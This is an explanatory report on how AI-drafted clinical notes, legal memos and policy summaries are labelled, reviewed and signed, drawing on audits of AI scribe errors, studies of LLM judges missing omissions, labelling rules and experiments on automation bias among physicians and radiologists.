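# Marking AI-written summaries and drafts in medicine, law and policy so that unreviewed work is not taken for reviewed

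## What does a reader need to know about the status of an AI-written text?

Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, now draft clinical notes, legal research and evidence reviews. Their drafts are fluent and correctly formatted, so a page that nobody has read looks the same as one that a specialist has carefully corrected. Clinics, law offices, governments and software companies have responded with marks such as printed labels, hidden watermarks, fields in a record and signatures. A status signal is any such mark that shows a reader or a computer where a text came from or whether and how it has been checked.

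Most of the texts discussed here are AI syntheses, meaning that an AI system selected, condensed and combined material from several sources or from a conversation.

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It might reduce a family doctor's twelve-minute conversation with a patient from perhaps two thousand words to a hundred and fifty. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which only has to be faithful to what people said, from writing the note, which takes judgement about what matters clinically and what the record can safely leave out.

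A lawyer might ask a research tool whether a commercial tenant may withhold rent over a broken heating system. The tool searches a database, picks six decisions out of several hundred, summarises each in a sentence, and concludes in a memo that the tenant probably may. A ministry adviser might want one page on whether phone bans in schools improve exam results. The system goes through forty studies and returns four paragraphs that rely on eight of them.

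### Why a synthesis is hard to check

A reader can fully check a quotation by comparing it with the original, or a calculation by running it again. An omission, where a text leaves out a relevant fact, is harder to find. The lawyer with the rent memo can open all six decisions, find every summary accurate, and still not know that a higher court went the other way last spring in a seventh, because nothing in the memo points to that case. To find an omission, the checker has to go back through all the source material, which is the work the synthesis was meant to save.

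Omissions are common (in three published audits of AI scribes, they made up 54% to 86% of all errors), and the usual automatic check is bad at finding them. In this check, a second AI model, called a judge, reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single planted error, then ran eight versions of a judge on nearly all of them. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a removed fact, the figure was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The strongest judge missed, among other omissions, a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

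Fox and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because the question "is anything missing?" gives them nothing to look at. Detection improved when the model had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of their two methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the clean ones. Fox works for Composo, which has its own evaluation product, but the same pattern appears well outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), AI reviewers correcting answer keys for a language task caught 71% to 86% of the planted wrong entries but only 10% to 15% of the deletions.

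People may not share this weakness in spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as plain errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

Omissions are harder to judge than errors such as a wrong dose, because a missing fact is an error only if it belonged in the text, and that depends on what the reader needs the text for. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study from the same group, cites work in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine and agreed with each other only modestly. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for those six patients, and 21 of the 36 handwritten notes lacked the same item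 as the AI draft. The missing items may not have mattered much, or most of the physicians may have missed them too.

### Four questions that one label blurs

Someone deciding how far to rely on a text like this needs to know four things:

- Who or what wrote it?
- What does it rest on?
- Who checked it, and how?
- Who answers for it?

A text's provenance is the record of which system or person produced it, from what sources, and when. Its verification status is the checking it has had. A full statement of that status covers who checked the text, against what, how much of it they checked, and which version. The version matters because software can rewrite a page in a second. In its guidelines on labelling under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) treats a text as AI-generated again if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. A person who answers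 for a text usually does so through an attestation, a statement under their name that they have reviewed it and take responsibility for it.

How a text was produced does not determine how it was reviewed. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) makes this argument about academic writing and proposes a separate scale for each. The production scale runs from fully human work to a multi-step AI pipeline. The review scale runs from no review through automated checks, partial human review and full human review to independent validation. Any position on one scale can go with any position on the other, so "AI-generated" can describe both a paragraph that an expert reviewed in full and one that nobody reviewed. The invented cases below show this in medicine, law and policy.

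| Text | Who or what wrote it | What it rests on | Who checked it, and how | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letter typed at the end of a long clinic | A doctor | Memory of the visit | Nobody | The doctor |
| Clinical note from an AI scribe, signed unread | An AI system | The recorded consultation | Nobody | The doctor |
| Evidence summary for a minister | An AI system | Eight named studies | An analyst, line by line against the studies | The head of the analysis unit |
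| Article on a news website | An AI system | Unknown | Another AI system, then an editor for grammar | Nobody named |

A doctor's referral letter may also contain errors. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections and found at least one material discrepancy between every note and its transcript. The findings come from models applying a strict standard, but they are still a reason not to assume that a text is accurate because a doctor wrote it.

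Current labelling law mixes the questions together. Since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, the review must at least include fact-checking, so a spell-check or a cursory approval does not count. The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024) similarly requires clinics that use AI to write to patients about clinical matters to add a disclaimer, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

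These rules are sensible about when to warn people, but they don't let the reader of an unlabelled text tell how it was written or whether anyone checked it. A person may have written it and checked nothing, or an AI system may have written it and a specialist reviewed it. The text may also fall outside the labelling duty, because the Commission's guidelines exclude internal documents, professional correspondence and a consultant's advice to a client, which make up a lot of what lawyers and policy staff read. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials in a university course, recommends labels that disclose the AI origin and, separately, name the person who verified the material.

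A reader cannot work out a text's status from its prose. Software that classifies finished text by its style has no information about how the text was produced. According to *Humanly* (2026), such a detector cannot distinguish a human draft that AI has polished from an AI draft that a human has edited. Information about the text's status therefore has to come with the text, or from a record kept while someone was producing it.

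### How professions marked status before AI

Hospitals have long worked with text that still awaits review. Overnight, a radiologist in training often reads an emergency scan and issues a preliminary report, and a senior radiologist issues the final one the next morning. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* describes the preliminary report as probably incomplete and intended for immediate decisions. It should carry a label distinguishing it from the final report, and the hospital should archive it because doctors may have acted on it. The final report is the definitive document and needs proofreading. If its findings differ significantly from the preliminary ones, the treating doctor has to hear about it as soon as possible.

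In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026) compared 993 overnight reports by trainees at a Nottingham hospital with the consultants' versions and found differences in 144 (14.5%). In 56 cases the difference could have changed the patient's treatment, and 45 of those were findings the trainee had not mentioned, so omissions are not unique to AI-written drafts. A two-year follow-up found no documented harm, which Dean and colleagues cautiously link to the consultant review each morning.

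*Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives a much lower figure for a hospital in Seoul, 759 of 171,419, or 0.4%, because it counts only patients whom the hospital called back after discharge. Of the 686 recalled patients the study could follow, 147 needed admission. Admission was more likely when the final report had taken more than nine hours. The label "preliminary" is useful in these hospitals because a particular person is responsible for replacing the preliminary report by a particular time, and delay can harm patients.

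Computer systems record the same distinction as a code. HL7, a body that sets formats for exchanging health data, defines the codes in *Diagnostic Report Status*, which also covers laboratory reports. "Final" means that the report is complete and an authorised person has verified it. "Amended" means that someone has modified it since, and "corrected" means that the change fixed an error. "Preliminary" means that verified early results are available and others are still to come. This implies more checking than a trainee's overnight reading has had, since nobody senior has confirmed that reading yet. A broader code, "partial", allows for unverified data. Anyone who labels AI drafts "preliminary" would need to say which of these meanings applies.

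Radiology also distinguishes between a report's author and its signer. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) calls for a clear indication on the report whenever the radiologist who signs it is not the one who dictated it.

Lawyers and researchers also distinguish texts by their status. A draft legal opinion doesn't commit anyone, and the lawyer may still reverse it. When a firm signs an opinion, it takes responsibility for the conclusion, normally to a named client and on stated facts and assumptions, but it does not guarantee that a court will agree. A preprint is a research paper that its authors post under their own names before a journal's referees have reviewed and approved it.

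Before AI drafting, these signals did not have to cover texts that no person had read. A trainee who dictates a preliminary report has looked at the scan, and a junior lawyer who drafts an opinion has read at least some of the cases. An AI draft can reach a file before anyone has looked at the draft or its sources, so readers can assume less from the word "draft" than they used to.

### The signals on offer now

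Developers, regulators and employers have proposed a range of signals for AI syntheses, and these bear on different questions.

A visible label is wording or an icon beside the text, such as "AI-generated, awaiting review". A watermark is a statistical pattern that the system adds to the text as it generates it, which a detector can find but a reader cannot see. A watermark is evidence only of who or what wrote the text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tests one family of watermarks, SynthID-Text, that AI providers report using.

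Record fields store the status as data in a file or database, as the HL7 codes do. They can include signed metadata, which is information attached to a file with a cryptographic signature that makes later changes detectable. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cautions that a valid signature does not make the recorded history true or complete.

Citations link each statement to the source passage meant to support it. Confidence marks show how likely a statement is to be right, or how well it matches its source. SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from scientific papers into tables, compares each table cell with the original document and shows the strength of the match on a graded scale (*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets*, 2026).

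A workflow gate is a step that stops a text from being filed, sent or relied on until someone has done a specified check. Gates can be informal. The Kenyan and Nigerian small-business workers in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) said they routinely cross-checked AI output before using or sharing it, and they considered themselves responsible for it. Designers can also combine signals. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) attaches a status, linked evidence and an owner to each claim, so that an organisation can see why it accepted one claim and blocked another.

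All of these depend on people who read and check, and people who work with machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. It can affect both the reader who skips past a label and the reviewer whose check the label reports. The audit of emergency discharge drafts found one outright invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, but the least experienced left it in. A label reading "reviewed by a physician" would have been true of all six notes, including the one that kept the error.

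## What do AI scribes get wrong, and what does a signature on their notes show?

About 40% of GPs in the UK say they have used an AI scribe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. The usual reassurance about the scribes' mistakes is that a clinician reads and signs every note. How reassuring this is depends on what the drafts get wrong and how thoroughly clinicians read them before signing.

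### From the consultation to the signature

A scribe produces a note in stages, and errors can enter at each one. First, a phone, computer or dedicated microphone records the conversation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that accents, speech disorders, fast talking and microphone position can all affect the result. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", which reversed the finding, and the patient was told they had the damage.

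A language model then condenses the transcript into a note, usually under fixed headings such as history, examination and plan. The note can misreport the consultation even if every word of the transcript is right. In one test consultation in *One note in three*, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately changed to a brace. Two products recorded the splint as fitted. One product also tended to leave out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient. It did this in both of its note formats, so the fault probably lies in how the product builds its notes.

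Many scribes also draft letters, suggest clinical codes and write directly into the patient's record. If a scribe is not connected to the record system, staff copy the text across by hand, which can introduce new errors or put a note in the wrong record.

The last step is the clinician's review. Clinicians have an advantage over most people who check AI-written summaries, because they took part in the conversation and may remember a fact that the note lacks. That advantage presumably shrinks if they wait until the evening to review the day's notes.

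### Examinations that never happened

*One note in three* ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. Fifty-seven were recorded British GP consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes, because Scribe A wrote two for each consultation.

An AI model searched every note for errors twelve times, eleven of them for one particular kind of error, and found 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then read the full note and transcript for each of these, with instructions to reject it if they could at all defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 candidates, including repeats, which the researchers estimated to represent about 265 distinct errors.

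Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified error. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Scribe A worked from a written transcript while B and C worked from replayed audio, so these rates don't rank the three fairly.

In ten telephone consultations where no examination had taken place, Scribes B and C recorded what the patient had said as something the clinician had observed. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash. Another doctor reading the note would reasonably assume that a colleague had seen the rash.

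The largest group of errors involved allergies and medication. One note halved a paracetamol dose, and another replaced the patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a recorded consultation about chest pain, what the patient said about allergies is unintelligible, yet the note lists an allergy to aspirin. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack.

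The scribes also invented details about patients' identities. One patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. None of these products was connected to a patient record, which would usually supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still contain a verified error.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had upheld. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. This agreement is less reassuring because the clinicians also judged all 13 candidates in the samples that the models had rejected to be real errors. Either the models were very strict or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error, and the study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

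The study also has no clinician-written notes for the same consultations, so it can't show whether scribes do worse than doctors. The same group's audit of 98 clinician-written notes, described above, found a discrepancy in every one.

### The same notes under a different instruction

The researchers then measured how much their strictness had affected the count. They had the harsher of the two reviewing models re-judge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, changing only its instruction. The model now had to uphold any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

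The lenient reviewer upheld every error that the strict panel upheld. Most of the difference between them comes from judgement calls. For example, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A reviewer can reasonably accept a misplaced fact because it is still in the note, or reasonably want it moved.

Neither standard gives the true error rate. The strict standard counts errors that are very hard to dispute, and the lenient one counts whatever a careful colleague would want to change. The results also depend heavily on the model. The second company's model, working alone under the same strict instruction, flagged twice as many notes as the first company's.

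A quoted error rate means little without the method behind it. *One note in three* cites a vendor's study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers of the same notes accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. If one vendor reports 9% and another 35%, the difference may only reflect the instructions their reviewers were given. NHS England sensibly tells organisations to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, but there is no standard way to produce those figures.

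The panel's strictness also helps explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in this study, against 54% to 86% in the published audits mentioned earlier. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidate errors for invented content and 6.1% of those for omissions. It often excused a missing fact because it appeared somewhere else in the note, even if a doctor reading the relevant section wouldn't have found it.

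### What physicians found in their own notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at a Californian health system who volunteered to use a scribe for two months in 2024. They produced 7,545 notes with it and assessed 356 of their own drafts, scoring each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. By this measure, 337 of the 356 drafts (94.7%) had no significant errors.

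"Significant" here means a score of 4 or 5. The physicians gave such scores to a draft that told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and to one that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed. They had at least some concern about 114 of the drafts, almost a third. The two studies' headline figures are therefore much closer than they look.

| Who reviewed the notes | What counted as an error | Notes with at least one |
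|---|---|---|
| *One note in three*: two AI models, with a third for ties | Anything that survived an attempt to refute it | 27.8% of 115 |
| *One note in three*: the second company's model alone | The same | 54.8% of 115 |
| *One note in three*: the first company's model alone | Anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% of 115 |
| Taylor: physicians assessing their own drafts | Any concern | 32% of 356 |
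| Taylor: the same physicians | Potential for serious or imminent harm | 5.3% of 356 |

The figures of 27.8% and 32% are close partly by luck, since the products, patients and reviewers all differed. The shares of notes with an omission were also similar, at 18% in Taylor and 15.4% in *One note in three*.

Taylor's figures are probably too low. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed, typically about four hours after the visit. The volunteers were early adopters, and most of them assessed fewer than the 20 drafts the project requested. But they knew their patients and could judge what mattered in a way that a model reading a transcript can't.

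### Do few edits mean a good draft?

Taylor also obtained data from the vendor on how much the physicians changed the scribe's drafts, measured as the number of words added, replaced or deleted divided by the number of words in the final note. Across the 960 notes with this data, the median was 9.0%, and 143 notes (14.9%) went into the record exactly as the scribe had written them. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

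The edit data don't show whether anyone checked the 143 untouched notes. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so even a conscientious reader could have left 15% unedited. But by the lenient standard in the table, almost every note needs some correction, which would suggest that errors in the untouched notes were missed. Comparing each note's edits with its errors would help, and Taylor's health system is only now looking into how the two measures relate.

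Counting changed words is also a poor way to measure how carefully a physician checked a note. Restoring the word "null" before "demyelination" changes only 0.25% of a 400-word note, while rewriting the opening paragraph for style could easily change 20%.

The results by specialty suggest that style accounts for a lot of the editing, and that heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean a bad draft. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors, but gave all 26 drafts they assessed the top score for quality. This is weak evidence, because the group had only three specialists, with 21 notes in the edit data.

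Taylor proposes a more modest use for the measure, tracking how it changes. If a physician's edits fall from 20% of the words to 1% over a few months, either the scribe has improved or the physician has stopped reading closely. Someone would then have to find out which, for instance by checking a few notes against their recordings. The next section covers experiments that measure directly what reviewers catch by planting errors in drafts.

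### Errors in approved products and in patients' records

Official approval has not kept inaccurate scribes off the market. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 scribes for clinics to buy. Each vendor had run the same two simulated consultations through its product, and medical professionals had assessed the notes. All 20 products made mistakes:

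- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 9 invented information, such as a referral for therapy or the statement that there were "no masses found".
- 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These are counts of products, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Supply Ontario approved the products after its own evaluators had found the problems. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, against 159 for the vendor's presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still qualified.

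Vendors also generated their notes offline and declared that they hadn't edited them. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified information was a more important finding than the invented facts that made the headlines. This reliance is the more general problem because it affects every claim a vendor makes, including those about security.

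Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected 44 accounts from members of the public, several of whom had found errors that the clinician had missed. One of them, a healthcare professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. The clinic eventually corrected it and called it a typo. Stanciuc describes two more cases that Healthwatch gathered. One note recorded advice from the doctor to keep taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

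People chose whether to send in these accounts, so the accounts can't give an error rate. They do show that wrong notes get past review and into real records, which neither the Ontario tests nor the audit of three products could show. They also show that a patient who reads the note and remembers the appointment can be a useful check. Healthwatch England also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, and 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text.

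It is still uncertain whether scribes make records worse overall, as Healthwatch England says. *One note in three* cites two comparisons that favour human notes. In one, 30 raters who didn't know which notes were human-written scored notes from eleven scribes below human notes on every aspect of quality. In the other, a vendor's own study, reviewers found invented content in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits. But one patient who wrote to Healthwatch said their clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

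The benefits are easier to measure. A study across nine NHS services in London, cited by Healthwatch England, found that scribes shortened appointments, gave patients and doctors more time to interact, and let services see more people.

Even randomised trials, which should be the best evidence, haven't settled how accurate AI scribes are. The three-arm trial by Lukac and colleagues, *Ambient AI scribes in clinical practice* (2025), tested two products and included 48,349 visits in the scribe arms. According to *One note in three*, the trial measured physicians' experience and collected errors through a survey instead of auditing the notes. A survey can only pick up the inaccuracies that physicians noticed, so even a trial this large can't show how many they missed when they signed.

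### What the rules ask of the person who signs

In July 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance under which a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. *One note in three* points out that this decision depends on the clinician actually reviewing the summary. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* explains that products that support diagnosis or treatment, or that take clinical actions automatically, still fall under device law. Two months before the MHRA guidance, the Ontario auditor had cited Britain's registration of scribes as medical devices as an example to follow.

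NHS England's guidance for organisations that adopt scribes, last updated in July 2026, tells them to make sure users review and approve the output before anything further happens to it. The guidance lists automation bias among the risks but has no rule on labelling a note as AI-drafted.

NHS England's separate advice on handling patient information, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, requires users to check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and to correct any mistakes before the text enters the record. Marking the text is only "good practice". For letters and summaries, the guidance suggests a closing sentence saying that an ambient scribe helped write the text and that the responsible professional has reviewed it. If the scribe isn't connected to the record system, staff can add the code "Audio Dictation" to the entry.

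The suggested sentence is useful because it states how the letter was produced, that someone reviewed it and who is responsible for it. But it doesn't show whether the professional compared the letter with the transcript or only glanced at it, and a template could print the sentence before anyone had read the letter. The code is much less useful, because a reader could easily take "Audio Dictation" to mean that a doctor had dictated the text.

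American authorities have said less. *One note in three* reports that in August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration's approach to generative AI in medical devices was still a discussion paper open for comment. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal policy for Congress, had found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy. Neither document, as described there, contains guidance on how a clinic should mark or sign a scribe's note. California's disclaimer law covers messages to patients.

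### What a later reader can see

Clinics in England don't have to mark notes drafted by an AI scribe, so a doctor who opens a patient's record a year later can't tell whether a clinician typed an unmarked note or a scribe drafted it. The doctor also can't normally see which parts of a draft the clinician changed. Some participants in the University of Oxford's *Public Workshops to develop Research into Ambient Scribes in General Practice* asked for a form of "version control" that would show how the GP had amended the draft.

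The evidence needed to check the note may also be gone. NHS England allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool. There are good privacy reasons for this, and the sample wording for patients promises that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. But deletion makes omissions almost impossible to find. A later doctor might spot an invented examination because the record says the consultation took place by telephone, but nothing in the note would show that the patient had mentioned a penicillin allergy if the scribe left it out.

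A signature therefore shows that a named clinician accepted responsibility for the note, which is valuable because patients and colleagues know whom to ask and hold to account. But the signature is weak evidence that the clinician read the note carefully, and almost no evidence that they compared it with what the patient said. Each of Taylor's 143 unedited notes would have the same signature whether the physician had read the draft twice or not at all.

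Ontario may try to make doctors' signatures on scribe notes more explicit. Doctors there had guidelines on reviewing the notes, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had done so. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors add a compulsory confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to explore with vendors whether future contracts could include this requirement. The auditor's office will check on progress after two years and again after five, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026).

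Such an attestation would remind doctors to read the note and make it harder for them to claim later that reviewing it was someone else's job. But doctors would be vouching for their own work, and the same audit criticised Supply Ontario for accepting such statements from vendors without checking them. Clinics could test the attestations by keeping recordings of a small random sample of consultations for a few weeks and having a second clinician compare them with the signed notes. NHS England's guidance lets organisations keep recordings to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy, which could cover such checks.

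## Do professionals catch the errors in AI drafts they are asked to check?

Experiments can test whether professionals catch errors in drafts, because the researchers put the errors in themselves and know what a careful reviewer should have found. This is a more direct measure than a clinician's signature on a scribe's note or a count of the words they changed, neither of which shows whether they found every error.

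### Replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer the messages that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 drafted replies in a simulation and edit them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

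- One misspelt the name of a medication.
- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians checking AI-drafted replies missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem in a reply about a child. Asked afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

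Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, but 65% or more missed each error. At least four physicians must therefore have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in, which is another reason not to treat edits as evidence of a thorough review.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group answering the same messages without drafts. Their experiment shows that the physicians let most of these errors through on review, but not how many they would have made on their own. A doctor writing from scratch might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug.

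### Diagnoses and mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

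According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and sensible next steps. Those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the set with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

This average probably understates how much a wrong recommendation lowers scores. It covers all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole loss came from the flawed cases, at about 28 points each. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the others could hardly have been misled by it. But the comparison group had correct advice, which may have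 raised its score above what those physicians would have managed alone.

Earlier evidence from mammography has the same limitation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories that guide follow-up care. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

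| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), still misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. But nobody read these mammograms without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from bad suggestions with the help from good ones.

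In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial tool that marks possible aneurysms and once without it. The tool raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. The three least experienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely marked spots as certainly normal without the tool, but only 7 with it. The three most experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 both times.

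The tool still helped the novices, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The study had three readers at each level, too few to establish that experts are immune to wrong advice, but it shows that wrong advice can do much less harm than the mammography figures suggest.

An AI system can also mislead by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. This is the closest parallel in this section to an omission in a draft, and it suggests that a reader can take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

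### When professionals don't follow the AI

Other studies found the opposite problem, in which professionals gain little from an AI that performs well. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which half of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult cases. These physicians scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those using conventional resources alone. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done better by copying its answers. They may have prompted it badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that didn't fit their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

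Physicians sometimes benefit from good AI advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on how they would manage patients rather than on diagnosis, and those with access to GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

Doctors in real clinics also seem warier of drafts than the physicians in Biro's simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies and almost always had to edit the ones they used. A doctor at work can discard a poor draft and write a new reply, whereas Biro's participants had to go through all 18. But the drafts doctors keep are presumably the ones that look right, and these could include a plausible draft with a dangerous gap.

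*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied from the chatbot in a trial with real patients. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors caught errors, because a doctor could adopt one wrong suggestion without writing a recognisably different note.

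Studies may disagree about automation bias partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers doing tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had little incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

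This can't fully explain the results with patient messages and mammograms, because those professionals were doing their own kind of work. But their mistakes would not have harmed any patients, so they may also have been less careful than usual.

People may follow bad advice and ignore good advice for the same reason. Sánchez suggests that physicians can't readily tell when a model's answer to an open-ended question is right, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as working it out. A radiologist, by contrast, can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it.

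### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers usually offer four explanations for over-reliance: checking takes effort, errors are rare, reviewers anchor on the draft, and responsibility is spread across several people. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

To check a drafted reply properly, a doctor has to read the patient's message, open the record, decide what the answer should be and compare it with the draft. This takes most of the work of writing the reply and usually finds nothing serious. In research by Mass General Brigham, 7% of GPT-4's draft messages would have been unsafe to send unedited. If a full check took two minutes, a doctor would spend almost half an hour checking drafts for every unsafe one. Skimming saves most of that time, and on most days nothing goes wrong as a result.

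Drafts can be especially laborious to fix when they miss the patient's circumstances. A Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations found that drafts often missed those circumstances and could add to clinicians' editing work, as reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

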